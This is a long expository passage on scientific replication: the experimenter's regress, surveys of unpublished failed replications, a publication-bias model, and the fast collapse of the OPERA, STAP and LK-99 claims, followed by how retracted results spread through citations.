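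In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general relativity predicts. His detectors were large aluminum bars at room temperature. A passing wave should make a bar ring very slightly, but heat and other disturbances also make it ring, so Weber looked for moments when two bars far apart rang at the same time. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing convincing.

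The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing these physicists in 1972, when the controversy was at its peak. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls eight interviews in Britain and America that year and another 14 in Europe and America. In 1985 he called the problem he had found there the "experimenter's regress". Physicists need a good detector to learn whether detectable waves reach the earth, but they can't be sure a detector is good until they know whether it should be detecting waves.

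The regress arises when scientists disagree about whether an effect exists, which is also when they most need a replication. It doesn't arise in most experiments. A student who measures the boiling point of water, for example, knows the right answer and so can tell when the thermometer is faulty.

Collins concluded that experiments alone couldn't settle a dispute like the one over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, so social processes had to, including reputation, persuasion and power. In his view, physicists who saw nothing could have suspected their own detectors instead of Weber's. He thought one critic's forceful rhetoric had persuaded them to blame Weber. By 1975 most physicists had rejected the claim.

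Allan Franklin, a physicist who studies the history of experiments, thought the critics had better reasons than that. They had calibrated their bars by giving them small electrical pushes of known strength. A bar that registers these pushes is working, whatever anyone believes about gravitational waves. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, summarizes Franklin's view that calibration can validate a result independently of its interpretation. Weber had also mistakenly reported that his bar and another group's had rung at the same moments. The two groups had recorded time differently, and the signals were about four hours apart.

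Collins replied that calibration assumes the substitute signal acts on the bar as a real wave would, which an electrical push might not. Some physicists moved heavy masses near a bar so that gravity disturbed it, but the pull of a nearby mass also differs from a wave from a distant star. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept the electrical test.

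Weber could have kept objecting, but he would have needed to explain why a bar that responds to electricity and to nearby masses should respond differently to a gravitational wave. The experimenter's regress means that a determined scientist can always find another objection, but some objections are better than others. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes a similar middle position, that the evidence alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but physicists had good grounds for trusting one side more.

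Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments, but the waves were much too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up. A claim to have detected something can therefore be wrong even when the thing exists.

### When the replicator gets the blame

The cancer biologist Mina Bissell warned in *Nature* in 2013 that laboratories trying to repeat a difficult experiment often lack the time and experience to master it, so their failures can unfairly discredit good work. Jason Mitchell, a psychologist at Harvard, went further in a 2014 essay, arguing that an experiment can go wrong in so many ways that a failed replication provides almost no evidence about the original effect.

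The psychologist John Bargh was known for a 1996 report that students walked more slowly down a corridor after a word puzzle that brought old age to mind. Stéphane Doyen and his colleagues in Brussels timed walkers with infrared sensors and found no such effect. In a second experiment they found it, but only when the people running the sessions expected participants to walk slowly. Bargh defended his finding in 2012 by publicly questioning the team's competence and listing ways its procedure had differed from his.

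Experiments depend on skills that are hard to write down. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 Dutch replication projects, mostly in psychology. Several of the researchers had expected to just follow the original instructions. One of them praised the paper she was replicating but said her team couldn't have reproduced its analysis without talking to the authors. In another project, an assistant had to put participants under stress by being strict and cold, which she learned by practicing and by copying her supervisor. If she had been too friendly, the experiment could have failed for a reason that wouldn't appear in a methods section.

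Original authors also seem to replicate their findings more often than outsiders do. Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research*, found 63 replications among 2,516 papers published from 2019 to 2025. About 82 percent of those that shared an author with the original study succeeded, compared with 60 percent of those that didn't. Skill could explain the gap, but original authors may also be less willing to publish a failure to repeat their own work, or may repeat the same mistake in both studies.

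A more basic weakness in Mitchell's argument is that incompetence can create an effect as easily as hide one. The chemists who made polywater got a positive result because their tubes were dirty. If the possibility of error makes a failed replication worthless, it should also cast doubt on the original success. Mitchell's rule would protect whoever published first, whether or not they were more careful.

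Bissell's warning is easier to defend, and a case involving her own laboratory supports it. Her group in Berkeley and another in Boston were sorting cells from human breast tissue and kept getting different results from what should have been the same procedure. William Hines and his colleagues explained why in 2014. When scientists from the two laboratories worked side by side, they discovered that one group stirred the tissue vigorously to break it up while the other rocked it gently for much longer. Both groups were competent, but nobody had thought this step important enough to specify.

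### Telling a missing skill from a missing effect

The breast-cell dispute ended because the two groups looked for what differed between their experiments instead of arguing about who was better.

| Check | If the second laboratory lacks a skill | If there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| The original laboratory prepares treated and untreated samples, and someone else hides the labels | The original laboratory can still tell them apart | Neither laboratory can tell them apart |
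| Both groups do the experiment together | They find the step that differs, and the second group can then get the effect at home | The effect disappears for the original group too, once outsiders control the labels |
| The second laboratory tests for a known effect of similar size | It misses that one too | It finds the known effect but not the disputed one |

The third check is Franklin's calibration applied to any kind of experiment. In the earlier invented calculation, one failure by a laboratory with an 80 percent chance of getting everything else right lowered a finding's chance of being true only from 95 to 79 percent. Suppose the laboratory first has to detect a known effect, and that a competent laboratory passes this test 95 percent of the time and an incompetent one 10 percent. A laboratory that passes then has a 97 percent chance of being competent:

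0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.974

Adding a single cheap control makes a failed replication much harder to dismiss. If a replication with that control fails to find the disputed effect, the finding's chance of being true falls from 95 to 33 percent.

None of these checks is foolproof. If two laboratories swap a contaminated sample, both may find the same artifact. Collins would also point out that a known effect may be easier to detect than the disputed one, so a laboratory that finds the known effect could still miss the other.

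Comparing methods can sometimes help explain why a replication failed. In one of the Dutch projects, researchers reproduced an original result with the old method but not with a newer one that they considered better practice. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the difference, since the same people used both methods. The result may have depended on a weakness in the old method.

Many of the Dutch teams also tried to settle the argument in advance by writing down what would count as a successful replication, and some sent their plan to the original researchers for comment. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found that most negotiation over results happened before data collection, whereas Collins had seen it happen afterward. Agreeing beforehand doesn't break the regress, because both sides could still have overlooked something. But researchers who have approved a procedure will find it harder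 to call it incompetent if they dislike the outcome.

### How many failures reach print

In a survey of more than 1,500 researchers that *Nature* published in 2016, more than 70 percent had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. *Reproducibility and replicability in research* (Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2025) cites these figures. They are the shares of researchers who had failed at least once, so the failure rate per attempt could be much lower. If 80 percent of attempts succeeded, a researcher who made six would still have a 74 percent chance of failing at least once.

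In a survey of 452 professors in the United States and India, only 34 percent of the US professors who had tried to repeat someone else's work reported a clear success, as did 15 percent of those in India. The rest described failures or partial successes, often because the original paper left out necessary details. One American sociologist blamed inexperienced graduate students who miscode the data, but conceded that open code could fix this.

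The most detailed figures come from biomedicine. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,630 researchers. Of these, 47 percent had failed to replicate another team's study, 10 percent had always succeeded and 43 percent had never tried, so about 82 percent of those who had tried had failed at least once. Roughly half of those asked about their most recent replication had published it, but this figure includes successful replications. A quarter did not intend to publish, and only 7 percent said journals seemed uninterested.

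Researchers often don't hear about failed attempts to replicate their work. In the same survey, 85 percent had never been contacted by another researcher who couldn't reproduce one of their findings, and only 11 percent remembered being contacted. Unreported failures probably don't fully explain these figures, because many laboratories may try to repeat the same few famous papers, which would leave most researchers with no failures to hear about. But the figures also fit what happened with Aβ\*56, where laboratories failed separately and mostly kept quiet.

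In a 2016 survey of 73 computing education researchers, 18 percent said they had published a replication and 19 percent said they had tried to publish one without success. Garcia and colleagues later repeated the survey in a modified form. The 29 respondents who had done replications reported an average of 2.7 each, of which they had submitted about two. Those who had submitted any had published most of them, although seven of the 29 had received a rejection.

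Null results follow a similar pattern. A null result is any result that fails to support the hypothesis under test, so most are not failed replications. *The state of null results* (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025) reports a survey of 11,069 researchers for the publisher Springer Nature. Among those who had obtained null results, 68 percent had shared them in some way, but only 30 percent had submitted them to a journal. One American medical researcher lost more than two years to a common method that didn't work and to poor commercial antibodies. Warnings had appeared, but only in brief remarks buried in two articles.

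All these surveys rely on volunteers, and people who have struggled with a replication may be more likely to answer. Only 7 percent of the biomedical researchers invited took part. But in every survey, many failed replications were never submitted to a journal. Researchers may be sensible not to submit them, since a negative paper can take a long time to publish, as Frolov's group found with its work on Majorana-like signals.

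In a Registered Report, a journal agrees to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96 percent of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose this format for claims they already doubt, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists normally predict their results correctly 96 percent of the time.

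### How a false claim becomes a fact

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how unpublished failures affect scientific belief. In the model, researchers repeatedly test one claim, usually in different ways. Journals publish some of the results, and readers update their belief in the claim after each paper. Once belief passes an upper limit, such as 99.9 percent, the claim becomes an accepted fact and testing stops. If belief falls below a lower limit, such as 0.1 percent, scientists discard the claim.

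Let α be the chance that a study of a false claim comes out positive, and β the chance that a study of a true claim comes out negative. If readers start with belief q₀ and see k papers, y of them positive, their new belief q is given by

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) + y ln((1 − β) / α) + (k − y) ln(β / (1 − α))

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, each positive paper multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 0.6/0.05, or 12. Each negative paper multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. Readers who start undecided therefore need only three positive papers in a row to pass 99.9 percent confidence in the claim, but eight negative ones in a row to fall below 0.1 percent. This reasoning is correct if journals publish everything, but readers mistakenly use it without allowing for the missing negative papers.

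Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and strict limits, a false claim is likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20 percent as likely to be published as positive ones. Most studies of a false claim are negative, but if few of them are published, the occasional false positive outweighs them. The formula puts the break-even point at about 15 percent, below which the average new paper makes readers more confident in the false claim.

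Publication rates for negative results can be very low. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Only three of the 24 negative trials were published as negative, and five more were published as positive.

The invented 200 studies of a nonexistent effect, about 45 of which had something positive to report, show how misleading the result can be. Suppose that 90 percent of those 45 reach print, but only 20 percent of the 155 negative studies do. That gives about 40 positive papers and 31 negative ones:

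0.9 × 45 / (0.9 × 45 + 0.2 × 155) = 40.5 / 71.5 = 57 percent

Although fewer than a quarter of the 200 studies were positive, more than half of the published papers are. That is almost exactly the share a real effect would produce if each study had a 60 percent chance of detecting it, so a reader who assumes that journals publish everything would update to being practically certain of the effect. The same reader would have rejected it if all 200 studies had been published.

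In this example, negative results are 22 percent as likely to appear as positive ones, slightly above the 20 percent threshold. But that threshold assumes that only 5 percent of studies give a false positive. Testing five outcomes, as the 200 studies did, raises that rate to 22.6 percent without readers knowing, and raises the break-even point from 15 to about 84 percent. A field with flexible analyses therefore has to publish nearly all its failures to protect itself.

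Demanding more evidence doesn't help if the average paper pushes belief in the wrong direction, because more papers then increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. In one version of the model, with a false-positive rate of 25 percent, requiring more evidence made false facts more common whenever fewer than about 30 percent of negative results were published.

The model leaves out several things that help real scientists. Researchers sometimes lose interest in a claim before they settle it, and a false fact may conflict with other facts and attract suspicion. A failed replication also becomes more surprising, and so easier to publish, as more people come to believe the claim. When Nissen and colleagues added this last effect to the model, false claims became facts much less often. In their example from ecology, the first papers on body symmetry all linked it strongly to attractiveness or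 mating success, and negative findings began to appear only later.

An American materials scientist who answered the Springer Nature survey had published one of these late failures. According to *The state of null results*, the paper showed that false positives were the only reason anyone was pursuing a certain method of removing sulfur from coal. Research on the method then practically stopped. Many people read the paper, but few cited it, because hardly anyone was still writing about the subject.

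## Why did the OPERA, STAP and LK-99 claims fall within months?

The OPERA, STAP and LK-99 claims fell quickly mainly because they were so surprising that many scientists checked them at once, and because the checks took weeks or months instead of years. Failed checks were also news, so scientists published them. In September 2011, a collaboration of physicists called OPERA reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. In January 2014, biologists in Japan reported that a short bath in weak acid could turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells, an effect they called STAP. In July 2023, a company in Seoul claimed that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. LK-99 lost nearly all its scientific support in about three weeks, and the other two claims lost theirs in about five months.

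### OPERA's loose fiber

Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produced a beam of them, and OPERA's detector caught a few about 730 kilometers away, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.44 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, which would make them faster than light by

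57.8 / 2,439,281 = 0.000024

or 24 parts per million. The physicists put the statistical strength of the result at about six standard deviations, so chance was a very unlikely explanation.

At first OPERA could not time individual neutrinos, because each burst of protons that produced them lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, about 180 times as long as the effect. The physicists compared the arrival times of some 15,000 neutrinos with the shape of the proton bursts and calculated the shift needed to match the two. Critics suspected an error in this step, so CERN sent bursts of only about 3 nanoseconds in October and November 2011. CERN (2011) reported that measurements of some 20 neutrinos from these bursts did not change the original conclusion. The rerun answered this criticism, but it reproduced the real error because it used the same timing equipment.

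The collaboration found that error by checking its own apparatus, as Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain in the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*. An optical fiber 8.3 kilometers long carried a time signal from the surface to OPERA's underground clock. In December 2011, the physicists measured the delay along the fiber and found it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than when they had measured it in 2006 and 2007. A connector that wasn't screwed in properly had reduced the light reaching the receiver, so its electronics took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock therefore ran late, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

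A second fault had the opposite effect, making neutrinos seem late. The clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, and the error built up to about 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second cycle. Correcting only the fiber fault would have changed the result from 57.8 nanoseconds early to about 15 nanoseconds late. With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

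Old data showed how long the connector had been loose. Some particles from cosmic rays crossed OPERA and then another detector, LVD, about 160 meters away. The measured time between the two crossings jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians fixed the connection. The fault had therefore affected all the data behind the claim.

CERN disclosed both suspected faults on February 23, 2012, in a statement that Physics Today reprinted as *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012). Three weeks later, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported a measurement from a neighboring experiment, ICARUS, in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*. They had only seven neutrinos from the short bursts, but they could match each one to a particular burst. On average, the neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have,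 with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0. ICARUS used the same satellite time link as OPERA, but it had its own detector electronics and had measured its own fiber delay the previous December, so its result did not depend on the parts of OPERA's timing system that had gone wrong. In June, CERN (2012) announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, now agreed with the speed of light.

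OPERA deserves credit for asking other physicists to examine its result and for finding the fault. But it found the fault with a standard technique it had already used in 2006. Measuring the fiber again before September 2011 would probably have prevented the announcement.

### Two hundred papers on a result nobody trusted

Physicists began responding to the OPERA result before the fiber was fixed. Chodos (2011), in *Superluminal neutrinos?*, wrote that papers explaining or dismissing the effect began arriving almost immediately, at several a day. Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, counted more than 200 in six months. In quantum gravity, his own field, a result that inspired 200 studies in four or five years would be a sensation.

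Few of these physicists expected the result to survive. Amelino-Camelia, who took part in the debate, recalled estimating the odds against it at ten thousand to one. He thought many theorists would rather have a tiny chance of contributing to a revolution than be certain of doing sound but minor work. A surge of papers about a claim therefore doesn't show that researchers believe it.

There were good reasons to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away reached the earth within hours of its light. If they had outpaced light by as much as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years early. But they had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's neutrinos, so a new law of physics might have affected only those with higher energy. Within a month of OPERA's announcement, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow of Boston University raised a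 stronger objection. They calculated that neutrinos as fast as OPERA's should lose energy on the way by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS looked for these pairs and found none, which limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of OPERA's figure. Amelino-Camelia pointed out that this argument assumed a particular kind of departure from Einstein's relativity, so it could not rule out every model.

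Only some of the 200 papers relied on the finding. Cohen and Glashow's argument does not depend on it, and neither do the papers on possible errors in OPERA's clocks and statistics. The models meant to explain why neutrinos would outrun light lost their purpose. *The Phantom of the OPERA* (2011) cites at least three papers on OPERA theory published in journals that year, before anyone outside the collaboration had heard of the loose connector. In October, CERN theorist Gian Giudice told Symmetry, in *Scientists still seek explanation for faster than light neutrino result* (2011), that no model explained the result.

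A refutation after five or six months comes too late to prevent most of this work. Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, studied nine surges of preprints in particle physics, including OPERA's. In the simplest version of his model, the number of new papers a day is inversely proportional to the time since the announcement, so the expected total after T days is

N(T) = a (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

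where a sets the size of the surge. By this formula, 56 percent of the papers that appear in the first 190 days appear in the first two weeks. Backović needed a second adjustable number to fit the real surges, and he counted citations, which include attacks. The formula still shows why even a quick correction saves theorists little time.

### STAP cells

Pluripotent cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Biologists already knew how to make them from adult cells by adding four proteins that control genes, but the method was complicated and inefficient. In January 2014 Haruko Obokata of RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, and her co-authors described a much easier way in two papers in *Nature*. According to *Transient acid treatment cannot induce neonatal somatic cells to become pluripotent*, Obokata's team kept spleen cells from week-old mice in a weak acid for 25 minutes.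 Within two days the cells reportedly glowed green, a sign that they had switched on a gene typical of pluripotent cells.

Readers found problems in the STAP papers' images within weeks, and RIKEN began an inquiry in February. On April 1 its committee found that Obokata had committed misconduct by splicing a lane into a picture of a gel and by presenting images of a different experiment, taken from her doctoral thesis, as evidence about STAP cells. *Nature* retracted both papers on July 2.

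A laboratory that wanted to use STAP cells first had to make them, so follow-up research began with replication, as it had with Schön's transistors. The acid bath was so simple that many groups tried it at once, and lack of skill was a weak excuse for failure. In 2015 seven laboratories jointly reported that 133 attempts had failed. Some stressed and dying cells glow under a microscope without being pluripotent.

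RIKEN ran two replications. Niwa (2016), in *Investigation of the cellular reprogramming phenomenon*, followed the retracted papers and other available information and concluded that the effect was not reproducible. Aizawa (2016), in *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon*, described the other attempt, which Obokata made herself under supervision. The best evidence for STAP had been that the cells, when injected into an early mouse embryo, spread through the tissues of the growing animal. None of the cells she prepared this time did so, and because she had prepared them herself, the failure could not be blamed on someone else's lack of her technique.

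Genetic tests explained her original success. In December 2014 a second RIKEN committee reported that the surviving STAP cell lines matched embryonic stem cells that the laboratories already had. Embryonic stem cells are pluripotent, so they would pass the embryo test. The committee could not establish who had introduced them or whether that person had done so deliberately. Laboratories that copied the acid procedure did not reproduce her result because it came from contamination in particular samples, not from the procedure.

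The affair lasted only months but did severe personal harm. Yoshiki Sasai, a leading stem cell biologist who had helped Obokata write the papers, took his own life in August 2014, after months of intense press coverage. RIKEN had cleared him of misconduct but found that he bore serious responsibility for not checking the data. Obokata resigned that December and later lost her doctorate. RIKEN also decided to cut its developmental biology center in Kobe by about half, which affected many scientists who had not worked on STAP.

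### LK-99 and copper sulfide

All confirmed superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. On July 22, 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and their colleagues at the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a small company in Seoul, claimed that a material called LK-99 superconducts at normal pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127°C. LK-99 consists of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. The team showed that its electrical resistance fell sharply at a certain temperature, and released a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

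The LK-99 recipe was public and needed little more than furnaces and common powders. *Structure and lattice excitations of the copper substituted lead oxyapatite* (2024), which followed the recipe, describes heating lead oxide and lead sulfate at 725°C for 24 hours, making copper phosphide separately, then sealing the two products in an evacuated quartz tube and heating them at 925°C for 15 hours. By late August 2023, scientists had made dozens of replication attempts, Garisto reported in *Nature*.

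Early results were mixed. *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) cites one group that reported superconductivity, but only below about −163°C, and another that saw levitation. Then three explanations arrived within eight days:

- On August 7 a team at Peking University reported that its samples stood on one edge above a magnet because they were weakly ferromagnetic, like iron filings.
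- On August 8 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences traced the drop in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity.
- On August 14 a team at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart reported pure crystals of LK-99 that were insulators.

The recipe for LK-99 also makes copper sulfide, because for each part of LK-99 it leaves 17 parts of copper and 5 of sulfur. The Korean team had reported this impurity and the temperature at which the resistance dropped, 104.8°C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognized the temperature because copper sulfide changes its crystal structure at about 104°C, and its resistance falls steeply as it cools past that point.

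The Chinese Academy team tested this directly. Resistance did not drop in its sample with 5 percent copper sulfide, but fell sharply near 112°C in one with 70 percent. A superconductor must have zero resistance, and *First order transition in Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O containing Cu₂S* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported that none of the team's samples reached it. The Korean team had reported a drop from 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimeters, which is large but still leaves ordinary resistance.

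*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (November 2023) reports the most complete set of comparisons. It followed the Korean recipe closely and found the same anomalies, which also appeared in pure copper sulfide. LK-99 made without copper sulfide did not show them and had a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimeters. The faithful replication had therefore reproduced an artifact, as had happened with polywater. For LK-99, the explanation took only weeks, partly because a specialist already knew how the copper sulfide impurity behaved.

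In *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O* (2023), Puphal, Akbar and colleagues describe growing the Stuttgart crystals without sulfur. The crystals were transparent and purple, with a resistance of millions of ohms. Their magnetic susceptibility was about −0.00015, compared with −1 for a perfect superconductor. A supporter could still say that the original powder contained some rare form that the crystals lacked, particularly as copper was unevenly spread through them. The Korean team could have tested that by sharing its samples, but had not done so by late August. Copper sulfide already explained the drop in resistance and ferromagnetism explained the levitation video, so little evidence remained for the rare form to explain.

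Theorists responded to LK-99 as quickly as they had to OPERA. By August, calculations in at least four studies had suggested that LK-99 might have "flat bands", energy ranges in which electrons move slowly and interact strongly, which sometimes leads to superconductivity. The calculations relied on guesses about the crystal's structure. A group in the United States and Europe then measured the structure with X-rays and found that the flat bands came from electrons stuck in place, which cannot carry a supercurrent.

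Some work prompted by the LK-99 claim continued long after the claim had failed. *One-step synthesis of Cu-doped Pb₁₀(PO₄)₆Cl₂ apatite* (2024) gives the LK-99 report as the motive for studying a related compound, which turned out to be a semiconductor. The paper relies on the report only for its motive, since its measurements don't assume that LK-99 superconducts.

### Arsenic-based life: refuted in 2012, retracted in 2025

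In the three fast cases, most scientists stopped relying on the claim within months. A retraction may come much later, as it did for the claim of arsenic-based life. In December 2010 *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and her colleagues about a bacterium that could supposedly use arsenic in place of phosphorus, which every known organism needs. Critics suspected that the arsenic compound fed to the bacteria contained enough phosphate to keep them alive. *Science* published eight technical comments on the paper, and two studies in 2012 failed to replicate its findings.

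*Science* retracted the arsenic life paper only in July 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). An inquiry from a New York Times reporter, who was preparing a story on Wolfe-Simon, led the editors to reconsider; no new experiment prompted the decision. In 2012 the journal retracted papers only when data had been manipulated or when authors requested it, but by 2025 it would also retract a paper whose experiments did not support its main conclusions. Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* also connects the decision with the newspaper's profile of Wolfe-Simon.

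Most of the authors objected to the retraction, saying that nobody had alleged misconduct, that they had answered the contamination argument in 2011, and that the failed replications had not reproduced their conditions. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, asked why they had not used the intervening years to do the obvious experiments. His question is hard to answer, but he could have asked it with as much force in 2015, so the timing of the retraction had more to do with the journal's rules than with the evidence.

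*Nature* retracted the STAP papers in July 2014, five months before RIKEN announced its failed replications and the genetic results. The OPERA and LK-99 claims appeared as preprints, and neither case ended with a journal's retraction. OPERA's physicists replaced their preprint with a corrected version. Comparing how fast claims fall therefore requires a date other than retraction, such as when decisive evidence became public.

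### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones?

The table uses the date when strong public evidence or an official withdrawal undermined each claim. Other dates are possible, especially for the slow cases, where specialists had doubts much earlier.

| Claim | Time until it fell | Could outsiders test it quickly? | How surprising was it? | Did its authors help outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
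| LK-99 | 3 weeks | Yes, with a furnace | Very | They gave the recipe but not the samples |
| OPERA | 5 months | Yes, with CERN's existing beam | Extremely | Yes |
| STAP | 5 months | Yes | Very | They gave the procedure |
| Polywater | 19 months from the 1969 spectrum | Yes | Very | They gave directions and some samples |
| Schön's devices | About 2½ years | No, nobody could make the film | Partly expected from theory | They gave advice but no working film |
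| Majorana conductance | 3 years | No, each device differed | Expected from theory | They released the full data only later |
| Marrow cells that rebuild hearts | 3 years to the first failed repetitions, 17 to the calls for mass retraction | Yes, in mice | Surprising but welcome | They disputed the failures |
| Aβ\*56 | 16 years | Yes, but failures were ambiguous | Roughly what many expected | They shared protocols |

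An expensive test can still refute a claim quickly. Testing OPERA's claim required an accelerator, but the beam was already running and other detectors were in the same laboratory. A quick test may not be enough to end a research program, however. Two groups reported in 2004 that marrow cells did not become heart muscle, and doctors went on treating patients with them. Published recipes helped skeptics test LK-99 and STAP, but laboratories that follow the same recipe can also reproduce the same artifact.

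Surprise fits the pattern best. In the earlier invented example, a trusted finding still had a 79 percent chance of being true after one failure by a laboratory that was 80 percent reliable. A claim that starts at 1 percent is left with only 0.2 percent:

0.01 × 0.2 / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) = 0.002

Scientists who begin with strong doubts have little reason to blame their own technique when a replication fails. The heart claims are a partial exception. They contradicted the decades-old belief that the heart can't repair itself, but they also raised hopes of treating sick people, and supporters could cite early trials as evidence.

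Almost every claim had rivals with a reason to check it, so their presence doesn't explain why some claims fell faster. In the fast cases, though, rivals published quickly, often as preprints, while most laboratories that failed to find Aβ\*56 published nothing. A team did not have to invite scrutiny for its claim to fall quickly. The LK-99 team did not respond when *Nature* asked for comment, and its claim fell faster than any other in the table. Openness did help OPERA find its own error, and perhaps spared its members the suspicion that surrounded the STAP researchers.

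Few scientists had built careers on the claims that fell quickly, but this could be a result of the speed rather than its cause. Careers take years to build, so few could be built on a claim that lasts three weeks, regardless of why it fails. A fairer comparison would count the commitments made in each claim's first few months. By that measure, the marrow cell claim does stand out, because at least one patient had received adult stem cells before its first year ended.

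Eight cases are too few to separate these influences. Six factors, each present or absent, allow 64 combinations, and several of the factors tend to occur together. A surprising claim attracts publicity, which attracts rivals, and an easy test attracts more rivals. The sample is also biased toward famous claims, since nobody can include a false finding that remains undetected.

Ego depletion, the supposed loss of willpower after use, helps show whether claims fall quickly because they are surprising or because they are easy to test. Psychologists could test it cheaply on students with published tasks, but it seemed reasonable to most people, and eighteen years passed before 23 laboratories tested it together.

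## How far does a false result spread, and what does retraction undo?

Usually far less work depends on a false result than its citation count suggests, but retraction rarely fixes the work that does. Citations to the paper fall after it is retracted, though most papers that still cite it don't mention the retraction. Few reviews or guidelines that used the result are later corrected.

Researchers use citation networks, which link each paper to the papers it cites, to study how a false result spreads. A count of papers that cite the original directly includes some that merely mention the result and misses work based on the result that cites only a review. Counting papers linked to the original through other papers can capture that work, but it can also include papers that cite the review for something unrelated.

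### One retracted paper and 1,626 descendants

*Propagation of errors in citation networks* (Van der Vet and Nijveen, 2016) follows a single *Nature* paper through its whole citation network. In that paper, published in December 2012, Narayan and colleagues reported that blocking a protein called sirtuin-2 prevents a form of cell death. The paper was retracted in February 2014, after several groups reported that they could not reproduce the result.

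Two weeks after the retraction, the network contained 187 papers. A year later it contained 1,626, of which only 57 cited the *Nature* paper directly. One review that cited the paper was itself cited 111 times, and each of those citations added another paper to the network, regardless of that paper's subject.

Van der Vet and Nijveen read all 57 papers that directly cited the retracted article and found only two that showed any awareness of the problem. Of the 57, 37 were already in the database two weeks after the retraction and could hardly have mentioned it, but 18 of the 20 added over the next year also gave no warning. About half of the 57 were reviews, and all but one of these presented the finding as fact.

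To see whether the result had spread further, Van der Vet and Nijveen searched for papers that mentioned both sirtuins and necrosis, the type of cell death in question. Ten of these papers were indirect citers, and none repeated the retracted result. Their explanation is that researchers who use a famous result normally cite the original paper, which makes them direct citers. They suspected that a result from an obscure journal would spread more slowly but would more easily be repeated without a citation to its source.

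The case shows that the size of a citation network reveals little about how much its papers rely on the original result. It is weaker evidence that false results don't spread beyond the first generation of citing papers, because the second search for citing papers took place only 27 months after publication. Two later papers by unconnected researchers also suggested that Narayan's group had been right, so the result may not have been false.

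### What "harm" means in citation data

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, looked at a much larger set of papers and followed the chains for up to six steps. They reported that harm grows with distance from the retracted paper. This sounds as if errors multiply as they spread, but they defined harm as a shortage of citations:

harm = 1 − (citations to the paper / average citations to comparable papers)

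Comparable papers were those published in the same journal and field within a year of the paper in question. In the fourth year after publication, the median harm was 19 percent for direct citers, 27 percent for papers two steps away and 47 percent for those six steps away. The median for direct citers rose to 40 percent by the tenth year.

These figures don't show that the retracted papers caused the shortage, or that any citing paper was wrong. The formula compares each paper with an average, which a few highly cited papers can pull far above what is typical. If nine papers in a journal receive 5 citations each and a tenth receives 55, the average is 10. The nine papers then score 50 percent harm, even if none of them has any connection to a retraction.

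The scores also varied widely. In the tenth year, at least a quarter of the direct citers received no citations, while another quarter received at least 41 percent more than the average. It would be useful to apply the same formula to papers six steps away from sound research. Six steps reach so much of the literature that 47 percent may be close to an ordinary paper's score.

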